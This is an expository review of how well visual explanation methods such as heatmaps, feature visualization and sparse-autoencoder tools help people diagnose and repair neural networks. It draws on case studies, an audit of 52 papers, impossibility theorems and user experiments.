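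They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local patterns in the image and fits a linear model to the summary. The two were almost equal on horses, where the deep network had an average precision of 81.60 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier had 80.45.

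Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they mostly highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that gave the source of the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the data and found such a tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing these tags.

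To test the diagnosis, the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier's answer became "horse". These tests are much stronger evidence than the heatmap. However, the researchers did not change the classifier, so the case provides a convincing diagnosis but no measured repair.

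The deep network also had a fault, though anyone who saw the two sets of heatmaps would probably have trusted it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the fault when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but found it with SpRAy. This program computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so that a person needs to look at only a few groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horse images, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on portrait images, and tags on landscape images.

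In one group of the deep network's aeroplane images, the colour lay along the edges. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had filled the gaps by repeating the border pixels. Around an aeroplane this usually gives plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Filling the gaps in another way strongly changed its output.

Experts inspected a faulty network using a method that some of them had helped to invent, and they found nothing wrong. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it makes a manual inspection that finds no faults less reassuring.

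Another example from the same paper shows that a visual display may not be enough to decide what counts as a fault. A network played the Atari game Pinball better than people do, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and saw that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball passed over the switch repeatedly. This is a sensible way to score points in the Atari game, though a real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

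### CNNVis and DeepEyes

The horse case needed only heatmaps and a look through the data. Visual analytics systems link several displays so that a developer can move between them. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presented CNNVis, one of the most cited of these systems. CNNVis groups similar layers and neurons and draws a few representatives from each group, because a drawing of every connection would be unreadable. For each group, the developer sees the image patches that the neurons respond to, how active they are for each class, and bundled lines to the groups in other layers. She can also view the gradients and weight changes, which help explain why training has stalled.

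A network is overfitted when it fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. In one such network, several neurons had learned the same feature, which suggests that some were redundant.

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman's 2023 audit of research on visualization for machine learning, includes the most concrete repair made with CNNVis among its worked examples. An expert added batch normalization, which keeps the activity in each layer within a steady range, and retrained the network, and the error fell by 9 percent. But the CNNVis paper lists normalization among the ordinary components of image networks, as a way to speed up training and avoid poor solutions. An expert with a struggling network might well have tried it without a visual tool.

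Liu, Shi and colleagues developed CNNVis over twelve months with six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-authored the paper. Their involvement probably improved the tool, since the displays address questions that real developers had. It also makes the researchers' approval weaker evidence, because they knew the displays far better than a new user would and some had a stake in the result.

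DeepEyes, a system by Pezzotti, Hollt and colleagues (2018), helps people design networks. According to *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018), it lets them remove filters that are rarely active. Subramonyam and Hullman describe an analyst who used it on handwritten digits and found that a filter associated with the digit 5 also responded strongly to 3. The analyst concluded that this layer could not separate the classes perfectly. This is a correct use of the display, but the result is hardly surprising, since the 2017 survey by Liu and colleagues already describes a scatterplot in which a network misclassified a 3 because it looked like a 5.

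### An audit of a melanoma classifier

A more recent case includes every step from display to measured repair. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions in close-up photographs. Lapuschkin and Samek worked on both this study and the horse case.

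SemanticLens labels neurons automatically. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most and passes them to a second model, trained on pictures of skin together with text, which maps images and phrases into the same space. The average position of the patches represents the neuron. SemanticLens labels the neuron with the nearest phrase from a list the user supplies, if that phrase fits better than an empty phrase. Otherwise, a person has to look at the patches.

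Dreyer and colleagues took some of their phrases from the rule dermatologists use for melanoma, which covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. They added phrases for features that should not matter, such as rulers, hairs, plasters and reddened skin, which earlier studies had reported as spurious signals.

On the resulting map they found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. They also computed how much each neuron contributed to the network's answers. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers slightly towards "melanoma". If this is right, a plaster next to a real melanoma could make the network more likely to miss it.

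They tried two repairs. The first switched off the 40 neurons with suspicious labels, out of 512 in the layer before the output. The second retrained the network after removing the affected images and adding plasters, rulers and red tints to random training images, so that these artefacts no longer predicted the answer. On test images without any of them, both repairs raised the accuracy, especially for melanoma, where it went from 71.4 to 72.8 percent.

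Both repairs had worked by that score. But Dreyer and colleagues also pasted rulers and plasters onto clean test images and tinted others red. The network with the 40 neurons switched off was still highly sensitive to these changes, and its accuracy on harmless lesions fell by more than 20 percent when they added red. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect. The labels had correctly identified neurons that carried this information, but the network evidently carried it elsewhere too.

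The result for the red tint is also puzzling. If red skin counts towards "not melanoma", adding red to a harmless lesion should make the right answer more likely, yet accuracy fell. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from naturally red skin, or the contribution scores may only partly capture the effect of redness. Either way, the diagnosis guided a successful repair, though it was not fully correct.

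This is the strongest of the cases because the repaired network was tested on images where the spurious signals are present and misleading. But it is limited as evidence for inspection. The suspected signals came from earlier studies, so someone could have tested for them by pasting rulers onto images, without labelling any neurons, though SemanticLens also helped to find the training images to remove. The tool's developers also found the fault themselves, so we don't know whether a hospital's staff could do the same.

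SemanticLens can also find signals that nobody listed. In a standard ImageNet network, Dreyer and colleagues manually inspected neurons that were important for the class "ox" but matched none of their phrases. Some responded to palm trees, Indian people or watermarks. They generated pictures that combined palm trees, an Indian person and a cart, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five classes for more than half of them.

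### Tools for language-model features

Tools for language models have so far been built more for understanding features than for repairing faults, at least in the two examples here. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a system for searching the features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. Each of the model's 26 layers has 16,384 features, too many to read through. The user types a concept, sees which layers have matching features, and explores them on a map.

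In one ConceptViz scenario, a user searched for "plant" and picked a feature automatically labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool plots how strongly each sample text activates a feature against how well the text fits the label. One text that used "plant" to mean a factory activated the feature strongly but fitted the label badly, so the feature was partly responding to the word itself. The user then adjusted the feature's strength while the model completed a sentence about a garden. Raising it produced more botanical words, and suppressing it moved the text towards emotions and surroundings.

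Here the display revealed an error in the label. Nothing was wrong with the model, and nobody repaired it. Finding the error is still useful, because a developer who believes a wrong label may later make a wrong diagnosis.

Li and colleagues also had twelve students use the system for 40 minutes. The students' average ratings for its parts and its overall usability were all between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. They had no other tool to compare it with, and the ratings measure their opinion of the system, not how often their conclusions about features were right.

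*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for language models that classify text. SAEfarer comes closer to diagnosis because it ranks features by the model's errors. If a model sorts news into world, sports, business and science, a developer can ask which features are active in science articles that the model labels as business. The features at the top of the list should show what these mistakes have in common.

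Five doctoral students tried this for half an hour each. Some found features with high error rates where the confusion seemed reasonable, but they could see only a few words around each active token, so they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article was mislabeled. A developer would need to know which it was to decide whether to change the model or the data. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation, so a feature that is active in many misclassified articles may have no influence on the classification.

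### What 52 papers offered as evidence

Cases like these have long drawn criticism. In 2018 *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* called the subjectivity of such interpretations a major limitation, since they usually rest on what the method's own authors see in the pictures. To check how common the problem is, Subramonyam and Hullman collected 414 papers on visualization for machine learning from 2010 to 2022 and kept 76 that presented an interactive tool with clear tasks, design goals and an evaluation. They read 52 of these closely, spending two to three hours on each. CNNVis and DeepEyes are in the sample.

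| Evidence in the paper | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Opinions of users | 34 |
| An action that someone actually took because of the display | 27 |
| Description or measurement of an action's effect | 19 |
| An action that an expert user took | 15 |
| Tests of the algorithms behind the display | 10 |
| Measured performance of users | 8 |

A paper can appear in several rows. Of the 25 papers without a real action, 15 described one that somebody might take and 10 described none. Even the count of 27 may overstate the number of repairs, because an action isn't always a repair. One of Subramonyam and Hullman's examples of an action is moving neurons between clusters in CNNVis, which reorganizes the display but doesn't change the network.

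The 19 papers that report an effect mostly give a change in accuracy or error. This is some evidence that a repair worked, but it may not be enough. In the melanoma case, accuracy on clean images rose after a repair, although the network still depended on artefacts nearly as much as before.

The audit also found that the evidence often came from a small group of people. Forty papers involved experts in working out what a tool should do, but many didn't explain how the experts were chosen. In three papers the authors were the experts, and several papers consulted the same people to design the tool and to evaluate it. Many demonstrations used famous datasets that researchers had already explored thoroughly, and counted showing a known pattern as a success.

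Subramonyam and Hullman left out papers that focused on downstream use and on how people understand trust and fairness. Their figures therefore concern whether visual tools improve models, and don't directly measure whether the tools calibrate trust. Trust still often appears in the introductions of the 52 papers as a reason for building the tool, but without a formal definition. Because a paper needed some evaluation to enter the sample, the evidence in the rest of the literature is probably no stronger.

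### From one success to an average benefit

A good case report proves that a tool can help. Subramonyam and Hullman call this an existence proof and contrast it with showing that the tool helps on average. The average benefit is a difference between two probabilities:

benefit = P(developer repairs the fault with the tool) − P(developer repairs it without the tool)

One success shows that the probability of a repair with the tool is above zero, but not how far above. It also doesn't show how probable the repair was without the tool, which could be fairly high in several of the cases here. A developer in 2013 might have tried a smaller stride anyway, and one in 2016 might have tried batch normalization.

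The first probability is also hard to judge, because authors choose which cases to report. A tool that reveals a fault in one attempt out of thirty can produce the same case report as a tool that reveals one every time. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally don't describe how hard it was to find a successful example. They mention one exception, whose authors said they had explored a large number of possibilities before choosing their scenarios.

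A single case can, however, be very good evidence about the particular model it describes. Someone who wants to use the retrained melanoma classifier doesn't need to know how often SemanticLens succeeds on other networks. The tests with pasted rulers and plasters show directly that this classifier now depends less on them, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more on images that contain them. The tests don't justify trusting another network because someone inspected it with SemanticLens and found no faults.

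There is a reasonable defence of the case-report style. Much of this research follows the pattern of a design study, in which researchers build a system for a specific problem that experts have, check that it works there and write down what they learned. Controlled comparisons would be premature for a tool that may change completely within a year, and Subramonyam and Hullman accept that exploratory work of this kind has its own standards. But they object that many papers go on to draw general conclusions, for example that a case demonstrates the value of human knowledge in machine learning. The defence justifies using case reports to argue that a display is worth developing further, but not that using it makes models better, and still less that it makes them worthy of trust.

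Their proposals mostly ask authors to report what they already know:

1. All the datasets used in examples and evaluations.
2. Limits on the size of model or data that the tool can handle.
3. How long users need to learn it.
4. Where users got confused or failed.
5. Figures for the model, the development process and its use in practice, before and after the change.
6. The settings of any preprocessing steps, and how the authors arrived at them.
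7. How much time and effort the authors spent finding their examples.

The fourth and seventh would probably help most, because they would reveal some of the failures that case reports now leave out. The fifth would be more useful if the "after" figures included images or texts where the suspected signal is misleading, as in the melanoma study. Subramonyam and Hullman call their suggestions tentative, since nobody has tested whether they improve research. Even a paper that followed all seven would lack a comparison group of developers who looked for the same fault without the tool.

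## Mathematical limits on what a visual explanation can show

Mathematical proofs can sometimes show what a visual explanation will miss in a new network, which case reports cannot do. Researchers have proved such limits for attribution maps and feature visualization. These results concern the worst case, so they are easy to misread.

### Two networks with the same attribution

Suppose a developer can fade the hospital tag on a hand X-ray from absent (t = 0) to fully visible (t = 1) while the rest of the image stays the same. In two imaginary networks, the score for "pre-puberty" depends on t as follows:

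f(t) = t

g(t) = 4t − 3t²

Both scores go from 0 without the tag to 1 with it. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between a baseline and the image, so with the untagged X-ray as the baseline, it gives the tag an attribution of 1 in both networks. But the slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 4 − 6t, which is −2 at t = 1, so making the tag slightly darker would raise f and lower g.

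An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. The function h(t) = 4t − 4t² equals 0 both without the tag and with the full tag, so the tag would get no colour, even though a half-faded tag would raise the score to 1.

Each of these attributions correctly gives the effect of adding the whole tag, but it does not show the effect of a small change or whether the network uses the tag at all.

### The theorem on complete and linear methods

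Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem affects every method with two popular properties. They also cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers drew the doubtful conclusion, taking attributions close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

Write Φⱼ for the attribution of feature j on input x. Completeness again means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, but the baseline can now also be a collection of images, with X drawn from it at random:

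Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

If a model's features don't interact, the model is a sum of one function per feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … An attribution method is linear if, for such models, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a widely used method that switches features from their baseline values to their real ones and gives each feature its average effect over all possible orders of switching. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME lack these properties, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

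The theorem is about a test. A user sees the attribution for feature j and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when that feature moves a little, by at most δ. The hypotheses might be "it rises" and "it falls", or "it stays the same" and "it changes". Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take both figures for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the second hypothesis with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. No rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than this:

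specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Two conditions apply. The baseline must include values outside the small range under study, which a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as large enough neural networks with ReLU activations are.

To see why the theorem holds, pick any behaviour near the input and any number φ. Now build a model that behaves in the chosen way near the input but has attribution φ. If the model is a sum of one function per feature, linearity lets us look at feature j alone, and completeness then fixes its attribution:

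Φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

The first term depends only on the chosen local behaviour. The second also depends on the function's values far from the input, which we are free to choose. We can change the average over the baseline by tilting a straight piece of the function up or down until Φⱼ equals φ. Doing this with the same φ for one function that rises near the input and another that falls there gives two models with identical attributions and opposite behaviour. The functions f and g are a small example of such a pair.

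*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms for attribution, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar results. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that a particular reading of an attribution map is right.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The theorem describes the worst case, so one bad model in the class is enough to make it true. It does not show that a typical map of a typical network is misleading. Training may rarely produce such bad models, and a developer usually knows more about a network than what is visible in a single map.

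Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived cases. One example is the family of models ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, at the input x = 1. The slope there is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds ½. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average s, the attribution is a(1 − s) − 1. When s is between ½ and 1, the attribution is positive only if a exceeds 1/(1 − s), which is at least 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign when a is between ½ and 1/(1 − s), which is the case for about 29 to 31 percent of the models. These functions are much simpler than trained networks.

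The same researchers also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range and compared the network's actual response with the response suggested by the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on the images all the methods were comparable to guessing. The image result is limited evidence against heatmaps, because each feature in those tests was a single pixel and people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time. A heatmap could be unreliable about each pixel in a hospital tag but still useful about the tag as a whole.

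The plain gradient always correctly describes the effect of a small enough change to the input, but it is hard to know how small the change must be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what an explanation reveals about a model's predictions on other inputs. An explanation counts as informative there if it rules out some pattern of predictions that was still possible when the user knew only the model's output. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient is uninformative. Bending the function in a tiny region around the input can give it any slope there while leaving its predictions on any finite sample of other inputs unchanged.

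SHAP fails in the same way if the model can be a decision tree of any depth. (A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions.) Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a developer who looks through a thousand maps is, in their sense, no better off than one who looks at one.

That conclusion depends on the demanding standard that an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty. If a thousand maps all highlight the tag, it would be reasonable to think the network probably relies on it, even though some bizarre function fits the same maps. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work. Their proofs cover tabular data, not images or text, and they accept that such explanations can help with exploring data and debugging code. They are more worried about legal and safety-critical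 uses, where people expect an explanation to be reliable every time.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a broader result, that an AI cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. This is an even weaker objection to everyday use, because few people expect a heatmap to account for everything a network does. The paper leaves open the practical question of how faithful an explanation can be.

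### Feature visualization

Feature visualization optimises an image to activate one unit as strongly as possible, which shows where that unit's response peaks. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently on relevant test images. Feature visualization is unreliable in this sense, because people can build networks whose pictures are unrelated to their behaviour on ordinary images. This is a concern for auditors who examine somebody else's model, but less so for developers who inspect their own, since most of them aren't trying to produce misleading pictures.

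Geirhos and colleagues therefore also checked an ordinary network, Inception-V1. If an optimised image of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared the activity at every layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. A score of 1 meant the two were as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The optimised images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

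To test whether any unusual image would fail this check, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contained only kinds of object absent from the network's training data. Photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activity than the optimised images did, except in the last few layers. Being somewhat unusual is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the optimised images may be far stranger than the photographs in either collection.

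The check covered only the output units of one network, so the result may not hold for other units or networks. Passing it would also prove little. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a viewer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the unit detects cows.

Their theorem concerns how well a viewer can predict a unit's activation on a new image. It assumes the viewer has the exact images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activation values, which is more than any real tool provides. Without looking at the images, the viewer can guess the midpoint between the two values and be wrong by at most half the range. For a neural network, no way of interpreting the images guarantees a smaller error.

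The proof uses only two functions of one input that runs from 0 to 1. Both equal 0 when the input is 0 and 1 when the input is 1. One stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then rises, while the other rises to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. They have the same lowest and highest points, so the viewer gets the same pictures for both. But at 0.5 one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them.

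Geirhos and colleagues then work out how much the viewer must already know about the unit. The answers in this table are about guarantees, so "no" means that the pictures can fail, not that they always do.

| What the viewer already knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its activation? | Can the viewer tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
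| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The negative result for linear functions of several inputs depends on how the tool makes the picture. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty for large pixel values when they optimised their images. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w · I, the penalised score w · I − λ‖I‖² is highest at I = w/(2λ). The picture is then an exact copy of the weights, apart from its overall brightness, and the viewer can use it to work out how any change in the image would affect the score. Geirhos and colleagues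 acknowledge that a penalty could help in this case, but it doesn't solve the problem for deep networks, which are far from linear.

The theorem is another worst-case result. For every unit that a viewer interprets correctly, there could be another with the same pictures that the viewer misinterprets, but nobody knows how often training produces the second kind. In some experiments, people do better than chance when they use these pictures to predict which photographs activate a unit. This is compatible with the theorem, since their way of interpreting the pictures may happen to suit the units that networks actually learn. But a viewer can't know beforehand whether it suits a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues seem about right to recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and not to confirm them.

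Another response is to stop maximising the unit's activity. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) instead adjust an image until its activity at several layers is distributed like that of real photographs, such as those that activate the unit strongly. They report that people find the resulting pictures easier to understand. This approach should reduce the mismatch in the middle layers, but the theorem may still apply. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their proofs extend to showing people the real photographs that activate a unit most, because many different functions could fit the same examples. More realistic pictures may also worsen the problem with the cow and the grass. To counter this, Görgün and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to give less weight to activity that doesn't contribute to the unit, so their pictures inherit some of that method's weaknesses.

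### Defining the task

Many of these failures come from using a number to answer a question it wasn't designed for. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to ordinary statistics. An average summarises a set of data and is useful to someone who knows which questions it can answer. An attribution likewise summarises a very complicated function, but papers rarely discuss what question it answers.

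For the hand X-ray, the developer might want to know how much the tag adds to the score for "pre-puberty". Integrated Gradients can measure this exactly if the baseline is the same X-ray without the tag, because the attributions of the tag's pixels then add up to the difference in score. With a black baseline, the attributions of all the pixels add up instead to the difference in score between the X-ray and a black image. The developer could also measure the tag's effect without a map, by running the network on the X-ray with and without the tag and subtracting the scores.

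A narrower question is whether a network uses a feature at all, on any input. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this question can be answered. People often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the result is small. The paper first shows that this can go badly wrong, because a function can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. SHAP evaluates the model on artificial mixtures of data points, and the function's values on those mixtures can cancel out the feature's effect.

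A simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the calculation also covers the artificial mixtures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average then justifies dropping the feature. Their result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about behaviour near a single input. The remedy probably won't help much with X-rays, since shuffling every pixel separately would turn the images into noise.

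A developer may also want to know which features matter for the task in general, not just for one trained network. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be true to each trained model, stay the same after retraining, and put all the features in order. If the tag nearly always appears beside small bones, one network may rely on the tag and a retrained copy on the bones, and each map could be right about its own network. The researchers recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more models, which gives a stable result but reports interchangeable features as tied. Since refinement often involves retraining, a developer shouldn't assume that a map of the old network still applies to the new one.

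### Querying the model directly

The direct way to learn how a network responds to a change is to make the change and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many attempts this takes. Suppose that a feature can move over a range δ, that a change of ε in the output is large enough to matter, and that the output never changes faster than a rate L. If the user tries n random values of the feature, the chance of detecting that it matters is

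sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The specificity is 1, because a network that ignores the feature never changes its output. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five attempts give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The rate L makes this possible because it rules out a large response confined to a very narrow gap between the tested values. L is usually unknown for a deep network, and if it were 100, reaching 90 percent sensitivity would take about 575 attempts.

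The number of network runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. A developer who already suspects the tag can avoid most of these runs by fading the whole tag in and out as one feature. A developer with no suspicion has far too many possible changes to try. A heatmap can still help here, though without any guarantee, because checking a false lead takes only a few runs. The greater risk is that the heatmap leaves the tag uncoloured and the developer never tests it.

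LIME and some versions of SHAP also query the network, with parts of the input masked. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses information theory to derive a limit on these methods. The network's answers carry limited information, and no procedure can reliably recover an explanation too detailed for that information, even if a simple and correct explanation exists. A map of individual pixels therefore requires more information from the queries than a map of a few large patches.

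### Restricting the model

The impossibility proofs all require a rich class of models, so another way to avoid their conclusions is to use models that cannot behave so erratically. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change, and that SHAP values become informative for decision trees of limited depth. The reader of the explanation must also know the limit. "Informative" means only that the explanation rules something out, so an informative explanation may still be of no use for the decision at hand.

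Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar effect in feature visualization. They studied 84 units of an ordinary network, using earlier experiments that had measured how well people could interpret each unit. Units that behaved more linearly at the start of the optimisation were somewhat easier to interpret (rank correlation 0.36). A second measure of linearity, taken over the whole optimisation, showed no relationship with interpretability, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

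*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Methods that explain a model after training can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because standard training rewards only good predictions and does not tie them to anything a person could read. The alternative is to build that connection into the training, but this does not help someone who has to judge an existing model.

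## Tests of whether visual explanations help people predict a model

Worst-case proofs leave open how well people do with ordinary networks, but experiments can measure this. Suppose two groups of radiologists study the same hand X-rays together with the network's answers, and only one group also sees heatmaps. Both groups then get new X-rays and guess what the network will answer. If the heatmaps taught the first group something about the network, that group should guess better. Researchers call this task forward simulation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between the groups:

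utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation)

In a variant that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's answer, then predict what the model would do if the input changed. For example, they might predict whether the network would still answer "pre-puberty" without the hospital tag.

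Asking people to predict a model's output is a fair test of whether they understand it, because someone who understands how a model decides should be able to say roughly what it will do next. The test also doesn't rely on people's own sense of whether they understand. But it's easy to design a test that people can pass without understanding the model. If a model is right on 90 percent of X-rays, a good radiologist who knows nothing about it can predict 90 percent of its answers by reading the X-rays. Researchers therefore include many inputs that the model gets wrong. Some also remove the explanations from the new inputs, because a heatmap can reveal the answer.

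Even a well-designed test misses some kinds of understanding. A radiologist who has learned only that a tag in the image pushes the network towards "pre-puberty" knows the network's worst fault, but can't predict its answers on untagged images any better than before. If few of the test images have tags, she will score about the same as someone who learned nothing.

### Heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an early test of this kind. They asked 64 participants, all with a technical background, to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images, six that the network had got right and six that it had got wrong. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of these similar images, made with layer-wise relevance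 propagation.

Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the network's answers correctly, and those without predicted 55.1 percent, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). The network answered "yes" for 10 of the 14 photographs, though participants had no way of knowing this. Both groups therefore scored lower than the 71 percent they would have got by always saying "yes".

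Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 percent of its correct detections but 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses. They expected the network to be right on about two thirds of the photographs, but it was right on 43 percent. The study wasn't designed to compare these kinds of outcome, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that people overestimated the network on difficult images.

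The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Among participants who saw them, 84 percent of the features they thought the network used were things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 percent in the groups without heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why this barely helped with prediction. A heatmap doesn't show how much the score would fall if the ears were hidden. It also can't highlight properties of the whole image, such as contrast or brightness. And when the network misses a cat, the heatmap for "cat" is mostly empty.

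In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants saw images with the network's label and confidence score, and judged whether the label was right. This task is closer to what a radiologist does with a model than a strict prediction test is. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. Some saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in an image without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the new image, as measured inside the network.

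| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct judgements, everyday images (%) | Correct judgements, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against heatmaps, because people did about as well with a picture that contained no information about the classifier as they did with Grad-CAM. Any benefit from Grad-CAM therefore probably did not come from insight into the network. On everyday images, people did better with the nearest training images than with either. Among eleven machine learning researchers, the six who saw training images were also more accurate (76.7 percent correct) than the five who saw Grad-CAM (68.0 percent).

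On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the training images than with no explanation. These results are averages that include images Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool the network. When the results for unaltered dog photographs were weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs in practice, people did best with the training images.

The training images may help people spot wrong labels without teaching them much about the model. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, a viewer can learn what lorikeets look like from three photographs of real ones and see that the label is wrong, but she may be no better at predicting the network's next error.

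### Feature visualizations and real photographs

Feature visualizations are meant to show what a single unit responds to, so researchers test them by asking people to predict the unit's activity. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants studied images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time after studying synthetic feature visualizations, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. After studying real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and answered faster.

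The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 found a larger gap, 72 percent against 91 percent. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that the visualization method's inventors had picked as especially readable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

Real photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. A better defence of synthetic images is that they can separate features that usually occur together. Photographs of dogs show eyes and faces together, while an optimised image might show that an eye alone activates the unit.

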